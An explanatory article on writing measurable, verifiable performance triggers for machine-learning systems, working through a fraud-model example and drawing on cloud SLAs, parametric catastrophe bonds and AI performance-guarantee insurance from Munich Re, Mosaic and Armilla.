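# Writing Verifiable Performance Triggers for Machine Learning Systems

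## What is a performance trigger, and what makes it verifiable?

A performance trigger is a measurable condition in a contract that, when met, makes a payment or other remedy due. Parties who buy, sell or insure machine learning systems use triggers to define when a system has performed badly enough to require that remedy. These systems make mistakes even when they work as intended, so a single error proves little. The parties therefore have to agree in advance how many errors are too many and how to count them.

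A machine learning *model* is a program that developers fit to past examples instead of writing its rules by hand. For a model that screens card payments for fraud, the examples are old transactions, each with a *label*, the answer (fraud or not fraud) that everyone treats as correct. The developers' colleagues withhold some labelled transactions from them, and these form the held-out *test set*. Comparing the model's answers on the test set with the labels gives a score. The *metric* is the rule for calculating that score, including what to count and what to divide by. Two common metrics in fraud work are *recall*, the share of true frauds that the model catches, and *precision*, the share of its alarms that turn out to be fraud.

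Suppose a vendor sells a fraud-detection model to a bank that screens 1,000,000 transactions a quarter, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. The vendor promises that the model will catch at least 95% of the fraud, after measuring 96% in its own tests. That allows 100 missed frauds a quarter. At the tested rate the model would miss 80, which leaves a margin of 20.

### The parts of a trigger

Besides a threshold such as 95%, a trigger must specify where the data come from, the period or number of cases over which the metric is computed (the measurement window), who measures it, and what happens if the result falls short. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) uses a similar breakdown in its machine-readable language for service agreements on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Each objective has a metric, a provider of that metric, a window, a threshold and a comparison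 such as "less than". In the paper's worked example, the average wait for the first piece of an answer, over the last ten messages, must stay under one second. Jouneaux and Cabot found speed easy to specify, but quality was harder because there is no consensus on a quality model for AI software, and they had no precise metric for characteristics such as creativity.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* specifies every part of a trigger in commercial use. The agreement covers businesses that call Google's Gemini models over the internet.

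| Part | Google Cloud's uptime commitment | The vendor's bare promise to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Minutes without downtime as a share of all minutes | Share of fraud caught |
| Data source | Error rate on Google's servers; log files from the customer | Open |
| Measurement window | One calendar month, per project | Open |
| Threshold | 99.5% (95% for some short-lived models) | 95% |
| Who measures | The customer claims within 30 days, with logs; Google agrees the credit | Open |
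| What follows | Credit of 10%, 25% or 50% of the month's bill for the service | Open |

Google counts a minute as downtime only when more than 5% of valid requests fail and the minute is part of a run of at least five such minutes. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so at the 99.5% target the customer earns a credit once downtime passes 216 minutes. A failed request is one that returns a code in the 500s, the range servers use to report their own faults, so a fluent wrong answer counts as a success. In Shumaker's *The Artificial Intelligence Benchmark*, lawyers warn that a system can be "up" while its outputs are unreliable. The bank's vendor could have a perfect uptime record even if the bank lost money to every attempted fraud.

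### Four contracts that can contain one

The most direct place for a trigger is a performance warranty, in which the vendor promises the bank a stated level of performance and must itself refund or compensate the bank if the model falls short. AI vendors seem reluctant to offer even a weaker promise, such as a warranty that the product will match its documentation. Using data from the contract-rating company TermScout, Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* found that 17% of AI contracts included such a warranty, against 42% of contracts for online software generally. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 and rarely found terms specific to AI. Publicly filed agreements are a selected group, and private deals may differ.

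When a provider misses a target in a service-level agreement (SLA), it typically gives the customer a credit against later bills. Google caps the credit at half of the month's charge for the affected service and makes it the customer's only remedy. The credit does not depend on how much the customer lost through the outage.

The other two contracts involve an insurer. A vendor can buy a policy to back its warranty. The vendor pays the premium, and if the model fails to perform as promised, the insurer's money compensates the bank. The German reinsurer Munich Re illustrates this cover in its *Frequently Asked Questions* with a vendor who guarantees that a fraud model will catch all fraudulent transactions. Alternatively, the bank can insure its own losses from the model's errors. The bank then pays the premium, and the insurer pays the bank whether or not the vendor promised anything. Munich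 Re's example is a carmaker that relies on AI for its final quality checks.

Under indemnity insurance, the insurer pays the customer's actual loss, up to a limit, so somebody has to assess that loss after the event. *Parametric Insurance for Disasters* (Sengupta and Kousky, 2020) describes parametric insurance for hurricanes and earthquakes, in which the insurer pays a pre-agreed sum when an objective measure such as wind speed crosses a threshold. Both sides then accept basis risk, the risk that the payout differs from the loss.

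### Observable and verifiable facts

In all four contracts, the party who wants the money may have to convince an outsider that the condition occurred. Economists call something *observable* if the parties to a contract can see it, and *verifiable* if they can also prove it to a third party such as a court. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986), the managers of two firms sign a contract and then each invest effort in the relationship. Each manager can see the other's effort but cannot prove it to a court, so they cannot usefully write a clause that pays for it. The same holds for the private benefits each manager draws from the deal. The initial contract can therefore only allocate ownership, which includes the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out.

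Oliver Hart and John Moore pursued the idea in 1988. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, illustrates one of their results with a power plant that buys coal from the mine next door. Both sides make price offers, but neither can sign an acceptance until the coal has been delivered. If nobody produces a signed paper, the law treats the coal as a gift. The mine can therefore secure the plant's low offer by signing it and showing it to the court. The plant will never sign and show the mine's higher offer, since it would rather claim the gift. Both parties know both offers, but the low price prevails because it is the only one that somebody has both the means and the motive to prove. For the bank and its vendor, transaction logs and fraud records take the place of the signed offer, and a fact that both sides know may go unproven if the party holding the record would rather not produce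 it.

Some facts are not even observable. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) considers a client who pays for a strong model while the provider can quietly route requests to a cheaper one. Model outputs vary by chance, so the client cannot tell bad luck from a deliberate downgrade. The provider's savings can be large. In public test results for AI agents, the paper compares a model that succeeded 61% of the time with one that succeeded 50% of the time and cost less than a third as much to run. It proposes leaving the hidden choice out of the contract and tying payment to measured quality, under a rule that makes it in the provider's interest to use the better model. A performance trigger works in a similar way. The bank cannot base the contract on how conscientiously the vendor maintains the model, so it uses the model's recall instead.

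Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected in 1999 that clever drafting could make observable facts as good as verifiable ones. Hart explains their scheme with the same coal mine. Suppose, for illustration, that the mine's manager announces a cost of $50 a tonne and the power plant believes it is $40. The plant may challenge her, in which case she pays a large fine to a third party and receives an offer to supply at $45. If her true cost is $40, she gains by accepting, which exposes the lie, and the plant collects the fine. If her cost really is $50, she refuses, and the plant has to pay a fine for a false challenge. Because she can foresee this, she announces her true cost at the start, and no court has to investigate it.

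Hart thinks the theory cannot easily rule out such schemes. But eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published, he knew of no contract that used one, and he concluded that real parties are less rational than the schemes require. A fraud model raises a further difficulty, because the schemes draw out facts that both parties already know. Neither the bank nor the vendor knows the model's true recall, since some fraud goes unnoticed, so they would first have to produce evidence of that recall.

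### Three clauses compared

Suppose first that the vendor warrants that "the system will be accurate". If the bank's model began to miss a third of all fraud, engineers on both sides might agree in private that it was failing, but the bank would have no agreed number to put before a judge. Hart describes a similar problem with a power plant that needs pure coal but cannot list every possible impurity in advance. If ash turns out to be the problem ten years later, the mine may be within its rights to deliver ashy coal. The bank might even have to argue that the vendor had made a promise at all. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-313*, that state's version of a widely used American sales law, a factual statement or promise about goods creates a warranty, but a seller's mere opinion or commendation does not. Shumaker classes terms such as "state-of-the-art" and "human-like" as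 sales talk. The statute covers goods, so it may not apply to a model that the vendor runs as an online service, but a judge would still have to separate promises from sales talk.

"At least 95% accurate" sounds far better but is nearly as weak. In machine learning, accuracy ordinarily means the share of all cases that a system gets right. A program that approved all 1,000,000 of the bank's transactions would be right on 998,000 of them, an accuracy of 99.8%, and would catch no fraud. The trigger also doesn't specify which cases to measure. The Federal Trade Commission's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) concerns a tool for detecting AI-written text that Workado advertised as over 98% accurate. According to the complaint, the underlying model had been trained or tuned to classify academic writing, but customers were submitting marketing copy.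 On non-academic text written by AI, the model was right about 53% of the time. The commission's final order bars Workado from making claims about effectiveness that it cannot support with competent and reliable evidence. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) reports that the health technology company Pieces must disclose what any metric it advertises means and how it arrived at the figure. Both cases concern advertising, but the bank would also need to know what "accurate" means and how the figure is calculated, including on which cases, before it could enforce its 95%.

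The third version is a promise to catch "at least 95% of fraud confirmed within 90 days, on a random sample drawn by X", where X might be an audit firm. X draws 400 confirmed frauds. The bank's records show when it confirmed each one, and the model's log shows whether the model raised an alarm at the time. If it did so for 372 of them, recall on the sample is 93%, and an outside expert will get the same figure from the same files.

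To get this certainty, the parties count only fraud that somebody confirmed in time, although the bank cares about all fraud. A theft discovered on day 91, or never, isn't counted. The bank also does much of the confirming and stands to gain from the result. The parties still need to agree on a measurement window, because the 90 days are the time allowed for labels to arrive, and on what the vendor owes for a shortfall. It is also unclear what X should sample. In a random draw of 10,000 transactions, X would expect to find about 20 frauds. With 20 frauds, one miss gives a recall of exactly 95%, and a second lowers it to 90%. It would be better for X to draw from the confirmed frauds of one named quarter.

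## What do parametric insurance and service-level agreements teach about triggers?

The bank and its vendor need a number that an outsider can check, and parametric insurance and service-level agreements already depend on such numbers. Governments buy parametric insurance to get money quickly after hurricanes and droughts, and cloud companies use service-level agreements to promise customers a measured level of uptime. Some of these triggers have paid out as intended, but others have failed because of a rounding band, an outdated assumption or a definition of "error" that left out most errors.

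### How a parametric policy works

Jamaica's 2024 hurricane cover has a typical structure. The World Bank promised the government up to $150 million over four hurricane seasons and raised the money by selling a *catastrophe bond*, a loan that investors partly or wholly lose if a defined disaster occurs. According to CVF-V20's *Insights Financial Protection* (2024), published for a group of climate-vulnerable countries, the bond paid investors seven percentage points above the US Treasury rate for taking that risk.

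The *index* is the quantity that determines the payout. For Jamaica, it is the air pressure at the centre of a storm, in millibars, combined with the storm's path. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. The independent data source is the US National Hurricane Center, a public forecaster with no stake in the bond. The contract divides the island and the sea around it into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. The government can collect only if a storm's central pressure is at or below a box's threshold when it crosses that box. A payout function then converts the pressure into dollars. AIR Worldwide, a firm that models catastrophes, is the *calculation agent*, which applies the formula and reports the result.

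The World Bank's *Case Study Jamaica Cat Bond* describes the payout process for an earlier Jamaican bond with the same design. After a storm, Jamaica sends a notice to the calculation agent, who calculates the payout from the storm's pressure and track. The World Bank pays after receiving the agent's report. Nobody inspects damaged houses or disputes repair bills, so the money can arrive within weeks.

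The data source has to be independent of both sides. In *The potential of machine learning for weather index insurance*, Cesarini, Figueiredo and colleagues (2021) see a possible conflict of interest when a government that would receive the payout also runs the weather stations. They prefer satellite data from outside research institutes. The bank is in a similar position because it confirms which cases are fraud.

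### Basis risk

Basis risk comes from a mismatch between payout and loss, calculated for each event as the payout minus the loss. If a storm does $2 million of damage, the mismatch is plus $8 million when the insurer pays $10 million and minus $2 million when it pays nothing. Ordinary insurance also leaves gaps, but the law firm Clyde & Co observes in its *Parametric Insurance Paper* that the reason for them is usually more obvious, such as a limit or an exclusion in the policy. A parametric policyholder can meet every condition it understood and still receive nothing.

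In *SMART*, a research proposal to a World Bank fund for disaster finance, Figueiredo and Martina (2018) treated a parametric trigger as a classifier, like the fraud model. The trigger predicts from weather data whether a loss has occurred, so a payout without a loss is a false positive and a loss without a payout is a false negative. They objected to the common practice of choosing triggers by rule of thumb or by accuracy, because the two errors rarely cost the policyholder the same amount.

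Suppose that 10 of the next 100 hurricane seasons will bring serious damage. A strict trigger would pay in 8 of those 10 and in 2 harmless seasons. A looser one would pay in 9 of the 10 and in 6 harmless seasons. The strict trigger is right in 96 seasons and the looser one in 93. But if a missed payout costs the government $50 million in emergency borrowing, and each needless payout adds $5 million to its premiums, the strict trigger's errors cost $110 million and the looser one's $80 million. If needless payouts cost $20 million each, the strict trigger is cheaper, at $140 million against $170 million.

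Figueiredo and Martina therefore proposed that the model output only a probability of loss, and that the policyholder choose the probability at which the policy pays, based on its own costs. They also planned to simulate a government's reserve fund over time, since several missed payouts in a row could do more harm than the same number spread over decades. Cesarini and colleagues later tested the prediction step on floods and droughts in the Dominican Republic from 2000 to 2019. Neural networks and another machine learning method identified the events much better than a simpler statistical model. Choosing the threshold is still a commercial decision, which the bank and its vendor would also face. A bank that loses heavily from undetected failure would pay more for a trigger that sometimes fires needlessly.

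### Three payout functions compared

The parties must also decide how much the vendor pays once the index crosses the threshold. Suppose each fraud the bank's model misses costs the bank $500, and the vendor's payments are capped at $100,000 a quarter. The 95% promise allows 100 misses a quarter, so only misses beyond those count as loss. Under an all-or-nothing clause, the vendor owes the full $100,000 whenever recall falls below 95%. Under a stepped clause, it owes $50,000 below 95% and $100,000 below 90%. Under a linear clause, it owes $10,000 for each percentage point below 95%, up to the cap.

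| Recall | Misses beyond 100 | Bank's loss | All-or-nothing | Stepped | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 94.9% | 2 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| 93% | 40 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| 88% | 140 | $70,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| 80% | 300 | $150,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

At 94.9% recall, the all-or-nothing clause pays a hundred times the bank's loss, and a single disputed fraud record can determine whether it pays. The linear clause matches the loss at every level up to its cap, but only because the example fixes the cost of a missed fraud at $500. If the average were $800, the bank would lose $32,000 at 93% recall and receive $20,000.

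A steep payout function also raises the stakes of measurement error, as investors in a Mexican bond discovered in 2015.

### Hurricane Patricia and the MultiCat bond

Mexico's disaster fund, Fonden, bought cover through a state insurer, Agroasemex, which reinsured the risk with the Swiss Re group. In 2012, Swiss Re passed the risk on to investors through a Cayman Islands company. *MultiCat Mexico Ltd. (Series 2012-1)*, an entry in the trade publication Artemis' directory of such deals, describes the resulting $315 million bond. The bond included $100 million of Class C notes, which covered hurricanes on the Pacific coast.

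Investors in the notes would lose everything if the central pressure was 920 millibars or lower, and half if it was between 921 and 932, according to the rating agency Standard & Poor's in Insurance Journal's *Mexico Catastrophe Bond Likely to Pay on Hurricane Patricia’s Losses*. Verisk's *How Mexico Could Benefit from Industry Catastrophe Loss Aggregation* gives the same pressure bands. Above 932, Mexico would receive nothing.

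The notes had already come close to paying out once. When Hurricane Odile struck in September 2014, the first pressure reading was 930 millibars, low enough for a half payout. The Hurricane Center later revised it to 941, and in December AIR, the calculation agent, ruled that investors owed nothing.

Patricia became the strongest hurricane on record in the eastern North Pacific or North Atlantic while at sea, but it weakened substantially before coming ashore on 23 October 2015. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Patricia Tropical Cyclone Update* (2015), issued within minutes of landfall, gave a central pressure of 920 millibars, exactly at the edge of the full-payout band. The notes were due to mature six weeks later. Swiss Re asked for a ruling on whether Mexico could keep the money, and Standard & Poor's cut the notes' rating to CCC-.

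AIR could not rule based on the bulletin alone. According to Artemis' *NHC's Patricia pressure uncertainty could be unhelpful for MultiCat*, the bond documents required the pressure figure to come from the Center's "best track", the data set its forecasters complete after reviewing all the evidence on a storm. That review appeared in early February 2016. Kimberlain, Blake and Cangialosi (2016), in *Hurricane Patricia*, reported that a coastal weather station had recorded 934.2 millibars and that a storm chaser slightly inland had measured 937.8. From these and other readings, they concluded that the storm had weakened faster than forecasters thought at the time, and that its landfall pressure was 932 millibars, give or take 2 or 3.

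That put the landfall pressure at the very top of the half-payout band. But the insured zone began offshore, where the pressure was lower, so AIR had to interpolate linearly between the last best-track reading before landfall, 878 millibars, and the 932 at the coast to estimate the pressure where Patricia entered the zone. Artemis' *MultiCat Mexico 2012 Class C cat bond notes officially a 50% loss* quotes one market source's estimate of about 923. AIR's report set the payout at $50 million.

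The parties had agreed in advance to use a straight line, but the storm didn't follow it. The line gives about 908 millibars for 20:44 UTC that evening, when aircraft data supported about 903. The Center's margin of error also mattered. If the landfall pressure had been 929, which is within that margin, the same method would have put the storm at about 920.5 as it entered the zone. In Standard & Poor's summary, that figure falls in neither band, so $50 million would have depended on how AIR rounded it.

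Timing could also have changed the result. The ruling took about three and a half months, and Artemis reported that the process was close to a time limit, after which AIR would have fallen back on the Center's original data. Those data made a full $100 million payout look much more likely. The Center had no duty to the bondholders or to Mexico to publish by a given date. Verisk, which sells commercial data services, argues that a commercial provider would be more reliable because it knows its role in the deal.

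The bank and its vendor could avoid most of this with little effort. Fraud records also change as customers withdraw complaints and investigators reopen cases, so the contract should specify which version counts and when it becomes final. It should also set a rounding rule. Because AIR was bound to a named data set and a formula, its ruling required little judgment, which probably helped the parties settle without a court or an outside expert.

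### Malawi's maize

A trigger can also be measured correctly and still fail. Malawi bought drought insurance for the 2015/16 season from African Risk Capacity, an insurance scheme set up under the African Union. The scheme's model uses satellite rainfall data to estimate whether a reference crop received enough water, converts any shortfall into the number of people affected, and uses that number to estimate the cost of helping them. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a critical report for the charity ActionAid, gives the terms. Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million. If the model estimated that drought had affected more than 1.39 million people, at a response cost above $58.58 million, the insurer would pay a share of the excess, up to $30 million.

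In May 2016 an official assessment found that the drought had left 6.5 million people in Malawi needing food aid. The model put the number affected at 20,594, so the insurer owed nothing. African Risk Capacity (2016) investigated and found that the model had worked as designed and that the satellite data agreed with Malawi's own rain gauges. The error came from assuming that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature. Many had switched to a 90-day variety, which the season's rainfall pattern hurt much more. Reeves reports that correcting this assumption raised the estimate to about 2 million people.

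The insurer then issued an amended policy and agreed in November to pay about $8.1 million. The money arrived in January 2017, months after Malawi had planned to begin distributing food. African Risk Capacity told ActionAid that there had been no negotiation, only an agreement to change the reference crop. But a senior Malawian official said that the insurer's staff had refused a review and that the government had to take its case to the board. In both accounts, the policy had no set procedure for correcting a wrong assumption. Any correction after the harvest therefore looked like a favour, and the German government, one of the scheme's funders, opposed setting a precedent for renegotiating payouts.

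Bavandi (2017), in *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness*, later examined the same model for the World Bank. He changed one input at a time, then several together, to see how much the estimated cost changed, and recommended listing the three or four most uncertain inputs for each country. Such a list could have helped Malawi before it signed its contract. The bank's fraud-detection contract also relies on assumptions, such as which kinds of fraud are common, that can become outdated as criminals adapt.

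According to Reeves, an earlier Malawian scheme never paid because it used a national average of rainfall conditions, and whenever one region had a drought, enough rain fell elsewhere to keep the average above the threshold. An overall recall figure could hide a failure in the same way. If the bank's model missed 80 of 2,000 frauds, its recall would be 96% and the vendor would owe nothing, even if all 80 were among the 100 cases of one type of fraud.

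### Jamaica after Beryl and Melissa

Before Jamaica's bond paid out, it also had a near miss, when Hurricane Beryl passed just south of the island in July 2024. Meenan's *Hurricane Beryl* puts the damage and loss at an estimated 1.1% of the country's annual output, but the bond paid nothing. Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's, quoted in Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond*, said the pressure had been one or two millibars too high in one or two zones.

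Meenan estimates that Jamaica narrowly missed a payout of $45 million, or 30% of the bond. The bond had a linear payout scale, which should soften a near miss, but the scale had a minimum payout, so Jamaica received nothing just above the threshold when it would have received $45 million just below it.

A report for the V20, a group of climate-vulnerable countries, called for a rethink of such rigid conditions. World Bank officials replied that a bond that paid more often would cost more, and that its conditions were clear from the start. "The parameter isn't the fine print, it is the print," said Michael Bennett of the World Bank's treasury. The World Bank seems to have the better argument on this point. Jamaica had bought the bond for rare, severe storms and held other cover for lesser ones, some of which paid after Beryl. In Malawi, by contrast, the index failed to track the disaster it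 was supposed to measure.

After Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, AIR found that the storm's pressure and path met the conditions for a full payout, and the World Bank (2025) announced that Jamaica would receive all $150 million. The World Bank (2026) and Jamaica's Ministry of Finance, in *Jamaica Secures US$200 Million in Hurricane Insurance Coverage* (2026), have since confirmed the payment. A regional insurance pool paid the country nearly $92 million more, according to the World Bank's *Jamaica Preparedness Delivers After Devastating Hurricane* (2025).

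AIR took nine days to confirm the payout for Hurricane Melissa, compared with three and a half months for Hurricane Patricia. AIR was the calculation agent and the Hurricane Center supplied the data both times, so the difference probably comes from the rules about which data would count. Nine days is too short for the kind of review that changed Patricia's figures.

The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) gives the terms of the $200 million replacement. Its modelers put the chance of any payout at 3.86% a year and investors' average annual loss at 2.48% of the bond. In return, investors receive a risk margin of 6.75% a year, about 2.7 times that expected loss. The scale again starts at 30%, so a storm like Beryl could produce another near miss.

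### Inside an uptime agreement

An SLA has most of the same parts, but the seller both writes the terms and checks the claim. For example, the *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) covers a service that gives customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, access to AI models. AWS divides each month into five-minute intervals, calculates the share of requests in each interval that did not fail, and averages these shares into a monthly uptime percentage. If uptime falls below 99.9%, the customer can claim 10% of that month's Bedrock charges in the affected region as a credit. The credit rises to 25% below 99% and to 100% below 95%.

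A 30-day month has 8,640 such intervals, so a total outage of 45 minutes brings uptime to just under 99.9%, and the customer gets the smallest credit. The averaging favours AWS when a customer's use is uneven, because an interval with no requests counts as fully available. If a customer uses the service for one hour a day and half of its requests fail each day, the idle hours raise its uptime for the month to 97.9%, and it gets back a quarter of its fees.

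The exclusions remove further failures from the calculation. AWS does not count problems outside its reasonable control or problems caused by the customer's settings or equipment. It also excludes unavailability from "underlying software that leads to repeated model crashes or an inoperable model". The clause doesn't specify whose software, and on a broad reading it could exclude some of the failures that a customer of an AI service would most expect the SLA to cover.

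To receive a credit from AWS, the customer must open a support case with "SLA Credit Request" in the subject line by the end of the second billing cycle after the incident, list every affected interval and attach its own logs. A customer that omits any of this loses the credit. AWS then decides whether the figures are right, without an outside calculation agent. As under Google's agreement, the credit is normally the customer's only remedy.

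The agreement does not cover whether answers are correct. AWS counts only requests that return a 500 code as errors, so a fraud that the model fails to flag counts as a success, as it would under Google's agreement. The definition also leaves out some server faults, such as code 503 (service unavailable), which AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Service Level Agreement* does count for a related machine learning service. *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) describes a newer AWS option for customers who reserve capacity in advance, and its 99.5% target is also for uptime.

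Because AWS bases the credit on fees, the credit can be far smaller than the customer's loss. If the bank paid $20,000 a month for a service that then failed for ten hours, its uptime would be 98.6% and its credit $5,000. If criminals stole $80,000 in those hours, the credit would fall $75,000 short of the loss. Nexilume Research's *TokenBank* (2026), which proposes financial contracts for AI services, makes the same point about Bedrock, that a provider can honour its SLA exactly and leave most of the customer's loss uncovered. An SLA credit works better as a price cut for poor service than as insurance.

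### Insured uptime

Parametrix, a New York firm that writes parametric insurance against technology outages, offers companies a way to pay customers more than their monthly bill. *New Parametric Performance Guarantee* (2025) describes a policy that backs a company's promises to its customers, made as an SLA or a performance warranty. The limits run from $2 million to $75 million, and insurers at Lloyd's of London carry the risk. The policy pays when a measure such as downtime crosses the agreed threshold, without a separate investigation of the cause.

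The announcement suggests minimum uptime, transaction throughput and processing time as benchmarks, which customers can adapt. None of them measures whether an output is right. Parametrix can monitor other companies' systems from outside, because anyone who sends a request can see whether an answer comes back and how fast. To insure the fraud model's recall, it would also need to know which transactions were fraudulent, and that information is in the bank's own files.

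## What do the AI performance guarantees now on sale promise, and are they insurance?

Munich Re insures the correctness of a model's answers, which Parametrix does not cover. It launched this cover, aiSure, at the end of 2018, and according to *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022), few companies bought it at first. Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, and Armilla, a start-up that tests AI systems and arranges cover for them, now sell similar guarantees. A bank that lost money to missed fraud could collect very different amounts depending on which product it bought, even though the products are advertised in similar terms.

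### aiSure's two triggers

Michael Berger, who headed Munich Re's AI insurance team, described two triggers in *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger* (Risk & Insurance, 2024). Under one, the policy covers every error, starting with the first. Under the other, coverage applies when a statistic such as the error rate crosses an agreed threshold. In both cases the reason for the failure doesn't matter, and nobody has to prove negligence.

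A first-error policy would suit the bank badly, because a model that performs exactly as tested still misses 80 frauds a quarter. At $500 each, the insurer would expect to pay $160,000 a year in claims and would have to charge more than that in premiums. With a 95% threshold, the bank bears the losses from the first 100 misses each quarter and pays a premium only for protection against unusual quarters. First-error cover makes more sense where errors are rare and each one is expensive.

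Berger also described two kinds of claim that Munich Re had seen. In one, a fraud-detection model happened to receive more difficult cases than its training data contained. The data scientists had done nothing wrong and the data had not changed in any systematic way, but performance dropped and the client made a claim. In the other, the relationship between the model's inputs and the right answers changed, and the client's monitoring and retraining didn't catch up fast enough. Its automated decisions lost money for the couple of months it took to restore performance. Berger had not really seen a loss that came from a data scientist's mistake. He didn't say how many claims there were or how large they were, so his account shows what aiSure can cover but not how often it pays.

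Munich Re's *aiSure* also offers cover for legal liabilities such as discrimination claims, in addition to the cover for vendors and their customers described earlier. One client, Barkr, uses AI to value luxury goods that borrowers pledge as security for loans. Barkr promises to pay the difference if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re covers that promise. Another client, FUGU, sells fraud prevention to online shops with a performance guarantee, much as the bank's vendor would like to.

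### Why Mosaic calls its cover "parametric-like"

Mosaic began selling a version of aiSure in February 2026, with a limit of €15 million. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, gave three examples of promises the company might insure: a property valuation within 10% of the final sale price, a factory inspection system that detects 95% of defects, and a fraud tool that identifies at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. Mosaic writes the threshold into the policy, and the parties check whether the model met it by comparing the model's predictions with what happened.

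Mosaic's underwriters ask for past predictions and outcomes to judge whether a promise is realistic. The bank's vendor could not expect to insure the 98% figure, because that promise allows 40 missed frauds a quarter and a model with 96% recall misses about 80. The valuation example would need more precise wording, because "within 10%" could apply to every house, to the average error or to some share of houses.

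Bertram told Souter, in *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage*, that the cover is indemnity-based but "parametric-like", because it responds automatically when the model breaches a measurable threshold. Mosaic then pays what the vendor owes its customer. Under the linear clause described earlier, a vendor whose model reached only 93% recall would owe the bank $20,000, which Mosaic would pay. A fully parametric policy would pay a preset sum, say $100,000, whatever the vendor owed. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, reports that some insurers are using parametric triggers for AI failures.

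Mosaic's design leaves the vendor with little basis risk, because the payout matches what the vendor owes. The bank can still have a lot of basis risk if a missed fraud costs it more than the clause assumes. The vendor's insurance won't cover that difference, because the vendor's guarantee doesn't.

Insurance Edge's *Mosaic Teams Up With Munich Re on Cyber Cover* (2026) carries an announcement in which Mosaic says claims settle quickly, "without lengthy investigations". This is plausible when the guarantee contains a payment formula. It is less plausible in the example Bertram gave Souter, in which a mortgage lender makes loans based on a model's inflated house valuations. The parties could establish the overvaluation from sale records within months, but the lender may not know its losses until borrowers default and it has sold the houses.

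### Armilla's 2024 terms, clause by clause

One80 Intermediaries (2024), a Boston insurance broker, launched a warranty with Armilla in May 2024 and promised protection against lost revenue or expense from unreliable models. The *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024), which followed a month later, describes such a product unusually completely. The insured party is the buyer of the model, and the cover lasts one year and is renewable. Armilla promises that the vendor's service will meet the performance and fairness metrics in Armilla's own assessment.

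| Term | Sample term sheet | For the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Annual cost of the model | $240,000 |
| Deductible | None | Nothing to bear before cover begins |
| Premium | 3% to 5% of the subscription | $7,200 to $12,000 a year |
| Assessment fee | $10,000 to $20,000 | One fee, even if other customers buy the same model |
| Claim | Notify the vendor, allow a repair period, then file with Armilla | Losses continue during the repair |

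An insurer that charges a premium of 3% to 5% of the limit must expect to pay claims rarely. If every claim used up the whole limit, it would break even with one claim in every 20 to 33 years of cover, before costs.

The repair period is one reason to expect that. Berger's client needed a couple of months to repair its model. If a vendor did the same within the period allowed, the bank might have no claim for its losses in the meantime.

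The exclusions are the other reason. Armilla does not pay if the bank uses the model with data that are "missing, inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading" relative to the data Armilla tested. It does not pay if the vendor modifies the model in a way that changes its performance. It also excludes:

- cyber-attacks, and *adversarial attacks*, in which somebody designs inputs to fool a model;
- incidents that the buyer's cyber insurance covers;
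- outages of the systems that host the model;
- uses that conflict with the vendor's terms or fall within the model's stated limitations;
- faults in processing steps before or after the model that are outside the vendor's agreement;
- disasters, including disease and war.

This list covers much of what is likely to go wrong with a fraud model. Criminals design payments to get past the model, and an insurer could call that an adversarial attack. If the vendor retrains the model to keep up and recall falls, the modification exclusion applies. If the vendor doesn't retrain it, the bank's transactions gradually stop resembling the test data, and an insurer could argue that they are now incomplete or misleading. The bank could reply that its data are accurate and only the criminals have changed, and the wording supports either argument.

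If recall falls to 80% for two quarters, the model misses 300 frauds a quarter beyond the 100 that the promise allows. These extra misses cost the bank $300,000 over the two quarters.

| Why recall fell to 80% | Armilla's position under the sample terms | Loss the bank bears |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla's test had overstated recall | Pays up to the limit | $60,000 |
| Criminals changed their methods | Open to dispute | $60,000 to $300,000 |
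| The vendor's update made the model worse | Excluded | $300,000 |
| The bank's own software garbled the inputs | Excluded | $300,000 |

The table omits bad luck because chance alone could not produce such a result. If a model with 96% recall catches or misses each fraud independently, the number of misses per quarter typically varies by about nine from the expected 80. An unlucky quarter might bring 105 misses, which would cost the bank $2,500 beyond the allowance. A large shortfall nearly always has a cause other than chance, and the guarantee excludes most of the likely causes.

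That leaves a mistaken test by Armilla as the main cause of a large loss that the warranty would clearly cover. The last line of the exclusions supports this reading. There, Armilla is "only warranting the effectiveness and accuracy" of its verification services, which is hard to reconcile with the opening promise that the vendor's service will perform. On a strict reading, Armilla owes nothing if its test was sound and the model deteriorated afterwards. Even on a generous reading, the bank can recover no more than a year's fees, so the warranty works like a money-back guarantee. One80 describes the sheet as a sample with terms subject to change, and the warranties that customers signed may have been more generous.

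### What Armilla sells now

Armilla has since split its business into a warranty and a liability policy. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* describes the warranty, which funds the remedy if the AI misses a performance threshold that the vendor promised its customer in their contract.

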